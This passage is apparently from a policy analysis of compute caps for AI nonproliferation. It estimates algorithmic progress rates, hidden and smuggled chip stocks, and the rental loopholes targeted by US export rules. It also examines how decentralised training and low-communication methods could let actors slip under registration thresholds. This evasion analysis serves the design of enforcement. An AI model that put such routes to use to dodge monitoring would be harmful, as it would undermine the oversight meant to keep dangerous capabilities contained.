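Scher's results for individual capability levels ranged from about 1.2x to more than 19,000x a year across versions of the analysis, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Newer models may also look better than they are because developers train them to do well on popular tests. Even so, Scher and the critic made similar predictions about the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Scher predicted that it would fall about 20-fold in the year to September 2026,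 and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

The rate a regulator should assume depends on whether a model with the dangerous capability already exists. If a leading company has a model that can carry out the 32-step attack, others can copy its methods or learn from its outputs, and 20x a year is a sensible planning figure. If no such model exists and a treaty stops anyone from training one, developers have nothing to copy or learn from. The requirement will still fall as researchers find better methods, but more slowly, so the treaty's cap will stay useful for longer.

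### Whether a cap on compute also slows research

If researchers need large computers to discover better methods, a cap on compute will slow algorithmic progress too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

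Many of the experiments were small. Those behind the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, took about 4×10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips for a short test. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading a model over a cluster, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

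Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations a cap would have ruled out. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting it to eight H100s. These estimates overstate the effect, because researchers could have used less compute or run their chips for longer. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

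The study may understate how much compute innovations need. It counts the experiments in published papers but not the failures that came before them, and it often misses later full-scale tests. It also leaves out closed models and everything after pre-training. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take 10^24 operations on about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow research.

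The main contrary evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which found that some innovations become more valuable as training runs grow. In its experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000. Most of the other innovations tested had small effects that did not grow with scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts their combined effect at a factor of less than 10.

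By this account, most of the progress measured between 2017 and 2023 came from the Transformer and from Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. Developers kept gaining more from both because they built larger models. If a treaty stopped training runs from growing, those gains would stop too.

The extrapolation is bold because the largest experiments used only 10^18 operations. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or later training stages. Ho thinks these matter because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

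Steven Byrnes is more sceptical about steady progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that core learning methods, apart from a properly tuned Transformer, have improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take more than 17 years. But Byrnes counts better data separately. The recent program nanochat matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a hundredfold improvement in seven years, or just under 2x a year.

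Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed the development of the Transformer, but most of its value appeared only in much larger runs. According to Byrnes, discovering the Chinchilla correction took many huge training runs. An engineer who helped train GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. Under a cap, researchers could still come up with most of their ideas but would find it harder to tell which ones work.

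Nobody knows how much this would slow them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guesses that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware, so stopping that growth would cut overall AI progress to a quarter of its speed. A run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gave a similar result. In that run, if compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, AI that can automate coding would arrive in 2039 instead of 2030. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2029, the delay would be only about a year, because developers would already have most of the hardware they needed.

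Barnett's 2026 paper treats algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since researchers can't unlearn a method. It concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Whether moderate controls could last for decades

People who want strict controls disagree about how long they can work. In a short 2026 LessWrong post, Adam Scholl argued that one could probably train a superintelligence on a laptop in principle. He thinks today's methods are so inefficient that controls about as intrusive as nuclear inspections could delay superintelligence by years or perhaps decades, and that humanity would be foolish not to use them. But preventing it for centuries would require far more invasive measures, because someone would have to screen what people run on ordinary computers.

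Habryka replied that governments could stop the requirement from falling that far. They could restrict research into more efficient training and prevent chips from getting faster. They could also require AI chips costing more than about $1,000 to run only programs with an approved digital signature, as iPhones and game consoles already do. Habryka was about 85% confident that curbing large industrial research would be enough, because independent researchers would not lower the requirement that far any time soon. On this view, a choice between total surveillance and dangerous AI is more than 100 years away.

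Another participant guessed that a fast future laptop might perform 10^15 operations per second and a big future training cluster 10^23. By the time formula, algorithmic progress of 3x a year would close that gap in 17 years, and 10x a year would close it in eight. The gap would last a century only if the rate stayed below about 1.2x a year. Habryka's position therefore depends on research limits that nearly stop algorithmic progress, while Scholl's conclusion holds if they only slow it.

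Habryka and Scholl also differ about what the discovery would require. Tarleton, another participant, noted that Habryka assumes someone would first have to do expensive experiments, after which a single computer would be enough, whereas Scholl thinks a single computer might be enough without them. Inspectors can look for expensive experiments but would have little chance of finding a theorist with a laptop. Tarleton thinks purely theoretical work could produce a much more efficient method.

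Habryka pointed to nuclear weapons, where governments have discouraged research into cheaper designs. One reply was that physicists everywhere may legally study new lasers that could one day make uranium enrichment cheap, and that the authorities step in only when someone openly builds an enrichment system. Habryka accepted a similar rule for AI, under which related computer science would stay legal, but anyone who tried to publish a method that doubled training efficiency could expect a visit from the authorities. That might deter companies from investing, but it would leave much of the underlying theory unrestricted.

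People disagree partly about what counts as drastic. A $1,000 limit would cover the fastest gaming cards, which puts Habryka's rule at level 5. Habryka expects most people would hardly notice it. Tarleton objected that it would restrict far more people than nuclear rules do, but could see calling it no more invasive than those rules if general-purpose processors remained uncontrolled.

The evidence favours Scholl's view that the requirement will fall, since even the lower estimates imply large falls within a few decades. It is little help in judging Habryka's main claim, because no government has ever tried to stop this kind of research. Habryka also concedes that a sudden breakthrough is the big "if" and that it might justify giving up substantial civil liberties once the basic controls are in place.

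### A far more efficient way to learn

The formula assumes a steady fall, but a new learning method could cut the requirement a thousandfold at once. Byrnes doubts that today's methods are improving quickly, but expects a new one that would need very little compute to reach human level and would not depend on training data for its abilities. In January 2023, he gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming computer of the time could run a human-level AI at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the method efficient. That estimate covers only running the system, but the experiments needed to invent it could take much more compute.

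Past trends can't show whether or when such a method will appear, but a regulator can treat it as a yearly chance that the regime suddenly fails. If that chance is 1% a year, the chance of a breakthrough is about 10% over a ten-year regime and 26% over a thirty-year one. Lowering a training cap tenfold would not help much against a thousandfold jump. The available protections are limits on research, which might make the jump less likely, and defences that would still work after it.

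### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research could make the requirement fall faster without any single breakthrough. If they tripled the speed of algorithmic progress, 3x a year would become 27x a year, and the hundredfold margin would last 1.4 years instead of 4.2. Better methods could then produce AI systems that are better at research, which would find still better methods.

That loop speeds up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and slows if it less than doubles it. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho thinks many of them are biased downward by assuming that efficiency grows 3x a year, and upward by ignoring how much past progress came from larger training runs. Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year at about 15% if AI takes over AI research. After such a gain, a capability that needs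 10^26 operations today would need 10^21, which one H100 could perform in a month.

Ho considers slower progress more likely, expecting a shortage of computing power to hold research back. But automated researchers might get around the shortage by finding methods that improve results without larger training runs, or by producing better training data.

In the AI Futures Project's model, superintelligence arrives by default 1.33 years after AI that can automate coding, but the gap grows to well over five years if compute stops growing at the start of 2027. Extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold in the model, because experiments still need chips. If those assumptions are right, a limit on hardware would slow automated research as well as human research.

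Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. Even if that is right, faster research could still make narrower dangerous capabilities, such as automated hacking, much cheaper to reproduce.

Automated research would also weaken the controls meant to slow the fall. Interviews and whistleblower rewards work on human researchers, but a company could run thousands of AI researchers with only a few employees aware of the project. Barnett warns that such models could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference, without a large training run for inspectors to notice. A regime that relies on research limits would then have to monitor inference on large clusters as well as training.

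## Counting the chips already beyond control

If every government banned the sale of AI chips tomorrow, existing owners could still train and run models until their hardware failed. The chips that regulators cannot find or reach therefore set a minimum level of available computing power, which even the strictest sales rule cannot lower until those chips wear out.

Waiting for hidden chips to wear out is a poor plan. If a tenth of the working chips in a hidden stock fail each year and nobody replaces them, 59% still work after five years. If the compute needed for a capability has also fallen by a factor of three each year, the surviving chips can do what would have taken 143 times the original stock at the start.

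The 10% failure rate is only an illustration, and the evidence on useful life is indirect. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the American research group C4ADS, examined contracts and tenders from July 2025 to January 2026 and found one Chinese state institute still buying Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. A five-year-old design can evidently still be worth buying, but that doesn't show how long a single chip survives heavy use.

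### The world's stock and who owns it

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and that the capacity buyers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total was 20 million at the end of 2025 and additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, buyers would add about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to a little over 50 million.

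At that pace, the chips sold before a new rule starts would make up about 40% of the world's stock a year later and 15% after two years. Their share shrinks quickly, but their number does not. The share is the better measure if the worry is one country overtaking another, but the number matters more if the danger is a capability that needs a fixed amount of compute.

Most of the world's stock of AI chips is easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Inspectors would do better to start with owners than with AI developers, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents,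 less than a third of the world total.

### Smuggled chips in China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. It is slightly more than the 615,000 that SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, was using at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would supply most of China's AI computing power.

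Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, by counting chips that left the legal supply chain and by counting chips sold to buyers in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

Epoch AI added up the chip diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nine-tenths of it. The larger, at 141,000, is an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other comes from Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing chips are equivalent to 111,000 H100s. Neither allegation is proven. The Supermicro indictment covers $2.5 billion of servers but explicitly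 places only $510 million worth in China, although other passages imply that most of the servers went there.

Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. Epoch AI guesses that investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but the share could be from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper figure). The guess relies on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. This method gives 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

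Reselling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, which makes it possible to count sales. Reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales per dealer, between 204 and 12,000 chips in an ordinary year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. Its estimate is 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

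The combined range is narrower than either of these because Epoch AI averaged simulated results from the two methods. Averaging is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent, but both use some of the same cases and news reports. It also raises the middle figure, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A cautious regulator might plan for anything from 180,000 to 2.3 million.

Other estimates offer less support than they seem to. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates the total at 452,000 chips, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both this figure and Epoch AI's count of sales build on an earlier model from CNAS, which estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 on news of the Supermicro case alone. Trade records capture only a small part of the traffic. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 diverted shipments, together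 worth $13.4 million, and considers this almost certainly an undercount.

These chips are hidden from the US government but may be visible to the Chinese government. Their owners broke no Chinese law by buying them, so a treaty that China supported might get many of the chips registered. The 660,000 figure is therefore not an estimate of how many chips a secret Chinese project would have.

### From chips to training runs

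The number of operations that a stock of chips can perform is

chips × 10^15 × utilisation × seconds,

where utilisation is the share of their rated speed that they reach. At 40%, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.26×10^22 operations a year. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit rather than 16-bit precision, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. The ratio to an H100 is similar at either precision for most chips, so the formula still gives a fair estimate. A developer that trains at 8-bit precision could get up to twice as many operations.

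| H100-equivalents | Operations in a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2×10^23 | One-fifth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training |
| 100,000 | 1.3×10^27 | 2.5 times Grok 4, and above the highest proposed ban |
| 290,000 (low smuggling estimate) | 3.7×10^27 | 7 times Grok 4 |
| 660,000 (middle estimate) | 8×10^27 | 17 times Grok 4 |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 2×10^28 | 40 times Grok 4 |

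A training run lasting a year needs about 80 chips to reach 10^24 operations, 800 for 10^25, 8,000 for 10^26 and 80,000 for 10^27. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips is more than 3,600 times the number needed for 10^24. Better smuggling data would therefore hardly change the prospects of a cap at that level, because any plausible number of smuggled chips is enough to break it. To enforce the cap, inspectors would have to find the run itself.

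The uncertainty matters for a cap at 10^27, because to exceed it a project would have to gather more than a quarter of the smuggled chips if the low estimate is right, but only 5% if the high one is.

All these figures assume that one project controls the chips and uses them for nothing else, but the chips have many owners, many of whom use them to run models. One Chinese dealer described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and ChinaTalk questions how well smuggled chips would work in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them. But 300 H100s running for a year could perform 3.8×10^24 operations, slightly more than training DeepSeek-V3 took. Reaching 10^27 operations in the same time would take more than 250 such orders, and whether developers could combine them depends on how well they can link distant sites.

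### Chips rented abroad

A company can also use chips that never enter its country. ChinaTalk's count of the computing power available to China includes about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, more than from any other source.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign data centres | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
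| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The foreign figure is the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The other three rows add up to 1.8 million. A Chinese government speech, which a reader of the newsletter pointed out, provides a rough check. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure assumes 16-bit precision.

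Rented chips should not count toward the floor, because a data centre can cut off a customer the same day. This requires that the operator know who the customer is and that a government be able to make the operator act. On 19 November 2026, the United States brought in a rule that attempts this. Its export-control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips.

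The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to anyone who re-exports the chips or transfers them within a country. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned buyers.

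"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips perform just under 10^25 operations in a year, about three times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that operate as one, but a Chinese company can still rent enough for a year-long run ten times larger than Scher and colleagues would allow. The threshold is therefore a sensible way to slow China's largest developers, but it is too high to prevent a capability that takes 10^24 operations.

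The rule also shows that a government can sometimes influence how chips are used after they have left its control. Data centres that were providing significant computing power to these companies before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". That gives operators a reason to comply if they want to buy more chips. The threat is a weaker incentive for owners that never expect to buy from American suppliers again, and it gives smugglers no reason to comply.

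### What a secret Chinese project could hold

A treaty between the United States and China would bring far more chips under control, but each government would worry about what the other had kept back. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both governments can inspect. According to the plan's estimate, a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could end up with 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The estimate assumes that American officials also do their part competently.

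Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, reports that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is slightly above the top of the forecasters' 80% interval, so it is closer to a bad case than to an expected one, though the missing share could be larger still.

In the plan's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million chips. The forecasters' median was about 1.5 million when they published, before allowing for the chance of detection. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000.

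The forecasters calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that computing power is a main driver of AI progress and that the secret project would have very little of it. With roughly half of the 200 million chips going to AI research, lawful developers would have 200 times as many chips for it as a project with 500,000.

The plan is weakest in requiring developers to share their research, because a secret project would get each new method too. If someone published a way to train models with a hundredth of the compute, 500,000 chips could do what takes 50 million today. The forecasters would therefore have lawful developers improve their models mainly by adding chips, which the secret project cannot copy. But either government could use those extra chips in a race if the deal collapsed. Some critics would rather limit the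 number of chips, although a hidden stock of a given size would then be a larger share of the total.

Another objection compares the chips with human brains. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, near the middle of Carlsmith's range, 1.5 million H100-equivalents have the raw speed of 1.5 million brains. This makes it hard to argue that the hardware is too small for a superintelligence, though it is no evidence that anyone could build one with it within ten years.

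The forecasters had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. They think inspectors would probably find a project of this size, and that better verification tools would make them very confident by 2040 that none existed. The decade is the time available if inspectors never find it.

Even if the decade is right, it applies only to winning a decisive lead. The rough central estimate for training a model that can carry out the 32-step network attack is 10^26 operations, which 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform in six days at 40% utilisation. The secret project's distance behind the frontier would therefore give a government almost no protection against such attacks or against engineered viruses.

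### Phones and home computers

Billions of ordinary devices can also do AI calculations. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Slow connections and small memories make each device far less useful than its speed suggests. The post argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist that many devices, so the plan does not regulate consumer hardware for now.

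Under the plan, governments would reconsider their approach if production of consumer devices looked likely to reach about twice today's level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth. They could then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that the chips cannot train AI. Owners would not need a licence, although permits might raise prices. This would be a mild form of level 5, because the burden would fall mainly on manufacturers.

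Chip production is probably the wrong thing to watch if the danger is a fixed level of capability rather than the most advanced AI. Suppose a capability takes 5% to 10% of the world's devices today and the compute it needs falls by two-thirds each year. It would take 0.2% to 0.4% of them after three years and 0.02% to 0.04% after five, even if manufacturers never increased production. The plan's limits on better training methods would slow that fall, so its case for leaving home computers alone depends on those limits working.

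The 5% to 10% figure also covers only training, so it offers no reassurance about small open-weight models that are dangerous to use.

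## Allowing for training spread over many small sites

A training cap is easiest to enforce if every large run takes place in a large building. The British research centre GovAI argues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that large-scale AI development is detectable because it often requires thousands of specialised chips concentrated in data centres. Newer methods let developers train one model across distant groups of chips, so a regulator also has to estimate how small those groups can be and how much efficiency developers lose by splitting up the training.

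### Why large runs have stayed in one place

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of data to calculate how the weights should change. All the groups combine their results before starting the next batch, so one slow group makes the others wait. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the chips update each other several times a second.

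Home internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across many small sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that exchanging one full set of changes to DeepSeek-V3's weights would take about 8 days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training the model took roughly 235,000 such exchanges, so at that speed the run would last about 5,000 years. Developers have therefore put their chips close together and joined them with very fast cables.

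### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training means training one model on separated groups of chips that exchange updates rarely. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every group starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains its own copy on its own data for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
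3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to find the total change.
4. The system averages these changes and uses the average to update the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. Every group receives the new shared weights and begins again.

With eight groups, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. But the largest model had 400 million parameters, and most tests started with a model that had already received some ordinary training.

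The copies diverge between exchanges, which makes training less efficient, and the inefficiency grows with the number of groups. According to Epoch AI, using eight groups instead of one is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one.

The original DiLoCo also made every group wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes that requirement. A central program merges updates as soon as a minimum number of groups have sent them, and a group that breaks down can rejoin later.

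*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used its method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. On benchmarks, models trained this way averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventionally trained models. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Google also combined different generations of chips in one run without losing quality, so a regulator should not assume that old chips are useless for large runs.

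### One company with many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community pools its machines without a central coordinator. The two cases need different controls, though many people use the words interchangeably.

Large companies already do distributed training. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Their main reason for distributing training more widely would be electricity, because few places can supply several gigawatts to one site.

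Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The sites would exchange updates at every step, so the design does not depend on DiLoCo. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, as long as they can get the power for them.

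Distributed training gives inspectors more buildings to visit, but those buildings aren't necessarily hidden. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 chips. Distributed training also doesn't add many actors. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. Because one company coordinates the run, a government can order that company to stop it.

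A regulator can handle training spread over many sites by applying its threshold to all the chips one organisation uses for a run, rather than to the chips in each building. Cloud companies would have to share information about large customers, since a customer could split a run among several of them and no single company would see all of it.

### Volunteers on the internet

Decentralised training is harder to oversee. Contributors can join and leave during a run, so inspectors have no fixed list of sites. People who could not train a large model alone can do so together, which increases the number of actors even if nobody buys more chips.

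Shutting down a model is also harder. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the remaining machines reorganise when some drop out, and no company can switch off the rest. The finished model could also run on such a network. Kryś and colleagues found that no training network had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, although some developers were aiming for it.

The largest public run over the internet still appears to be Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, described in March. They trained 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes

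6 × (7.27 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

Participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Together, these measures cut traffic more than 4,000-fold. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much data. Llama did better on several other tests. Decentralised training can therefore roughly match a centralised model from 2023, although differences in the data make the comparison imprecise.

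Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run, but a government could have acted against the participants, the commercial storage service the run depended on, or the validator that chose which updates to use. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly above the 16-chip limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. But the organisers have published the weights, including those from intermediate stages, so nobody can now withdraw the model.

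A later run used less powerful equipment. In July 2026, Pluralis Research presented *Agora*, a system that divides the model itself among many machines. It trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. It processed 63% as much data per unit of computing power as a centralised run on H100s. The run used about 2.6×10^22 operations, one-nineteenth of Covenant-72B's total.

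A modest data centre can still do much more. In August 2026, the academic project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for pre-training. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 racks of Nvidia chips for about three months and would total 2.7×10^24 operations. That is more than five times Covenant-72B's total, so regulators still have good reason to monitor data centres.

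### How far decentralised runs could grow

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. The largest decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI considers internet training at frontier scale technically feasible, because developers can combine several ways of reducing traffic, but doubts that they will gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4×10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The hardware behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips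 could support a run of 3×10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimates from these comparisons that today's networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

The Bitcoin comparison is generous to training networks, because miners earn money directly from their machines, while a training network has to persuade people that the model will be worth something. Still, Covenant-72B's organisers paid contributors through a blockchain, so the comparison is not far-fetched.

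For a nonproliferation regime, whether distributed training can reach a particular dangerous capability matters more than whether it can catch up with the frontier. The table starts from Covenant-72B in March 2026. Its last column uses the earlier figure of 10^26 operations for the 32-step network attack and assumes that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year.

| Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Years to reach 10^24 operations | Years to reach 10^26 operations | Years to reach the network attack's falling requirement |
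|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5x | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2x | 1.1 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

If growth had continued at 20x a year, someone would have passed 10^24 by the middle of 2026, and by September the largest run would have used about four and a half times as much compute as Covenant-72B. No such run has appeared in public, so growth has probably slowed, though a single well-funded project could restore the trend. The table also leaves out lost efficiency. If a large network needed six times as much compute for the same result, reaching that result would take about seven months longer at 20x a year and 13 months longer at 5x.

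Developers might also avoid regulation by spreading training over many small sites. Modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that they could cross existing and proposed training thresholds with hardware too small to require registration, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. The modelling extrapolates from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters to models 10 to 300 times larger. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the precise figures very uncertain above 10^26 operations.

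A treaty would also change how long an illegal run is worth continuing. Rahman calculates that at today's rate of progress, a run should last no more than about four and a half months, because a later run with better chips, better methods and more money would overtake it. If a treaty slowed progress sharply, the limit would rise to about two years. A violator could then do several times as much computation with the same chips, but inspectors would also have longer to find them.

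### Following the chips

If developers can spread a large training run over many small sites, regulators have to track chips as well as monitor buildings. A chip registry would record each chip's owner, transfers, and disposal. Distributed training makes a registry more useful in one respect, because it is less efficient than centralised training and so requires a violator to use more chips.

Future chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Many chips already in use cannot support this, so a registry would have to rely on paperwork and inspections for them.

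Another option is to register clusters by memory as well as speed. In DiLoCo, each group has to hold a complete copy of the model, so its memory limits the model's size. MIRI, the American research institute where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, proposes such a rule in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips were slow. MIRI estimates that the rule would nearly double the cost of an illegal frontier-scale run and force its operators to use five times as many sites.

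The extra sites are probably a more durable benefit than the extra cost. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute requirement threefold a year, it cancels a doubling of cost in less than eight months. But every additional site still needs people to install and maintain it, and any of them might report the project. If each person who knows about an illegal project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 33% with 20 people and 98% with 200.

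Rewards could raise those chances. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which had passed the US Senate by May 2026, would create a similar programme for violations of chip export controls. Rahman suggests extending the idea to unauthorised training.

| Measure | Rahman's rating against non-state groups | Rahman's rating against states | Burden on everyone else |
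|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman recommends the first four together and rejects the last two. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried the measures against an illegal training run. They imply that a state is much harder to catch than a private group. A government can keep its own chips unrecorded, and foreign whistleblower programmes cannot easily reach its employees.

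### Whether chip tracking is enough

MIRI thinks these measures together would make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Heim and Pilz also think the fears are overstated, because few organisations can buy enough chips and governments can track large purchases. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training changes how developers use compute without reducing the amount they need, so export controls still matter.

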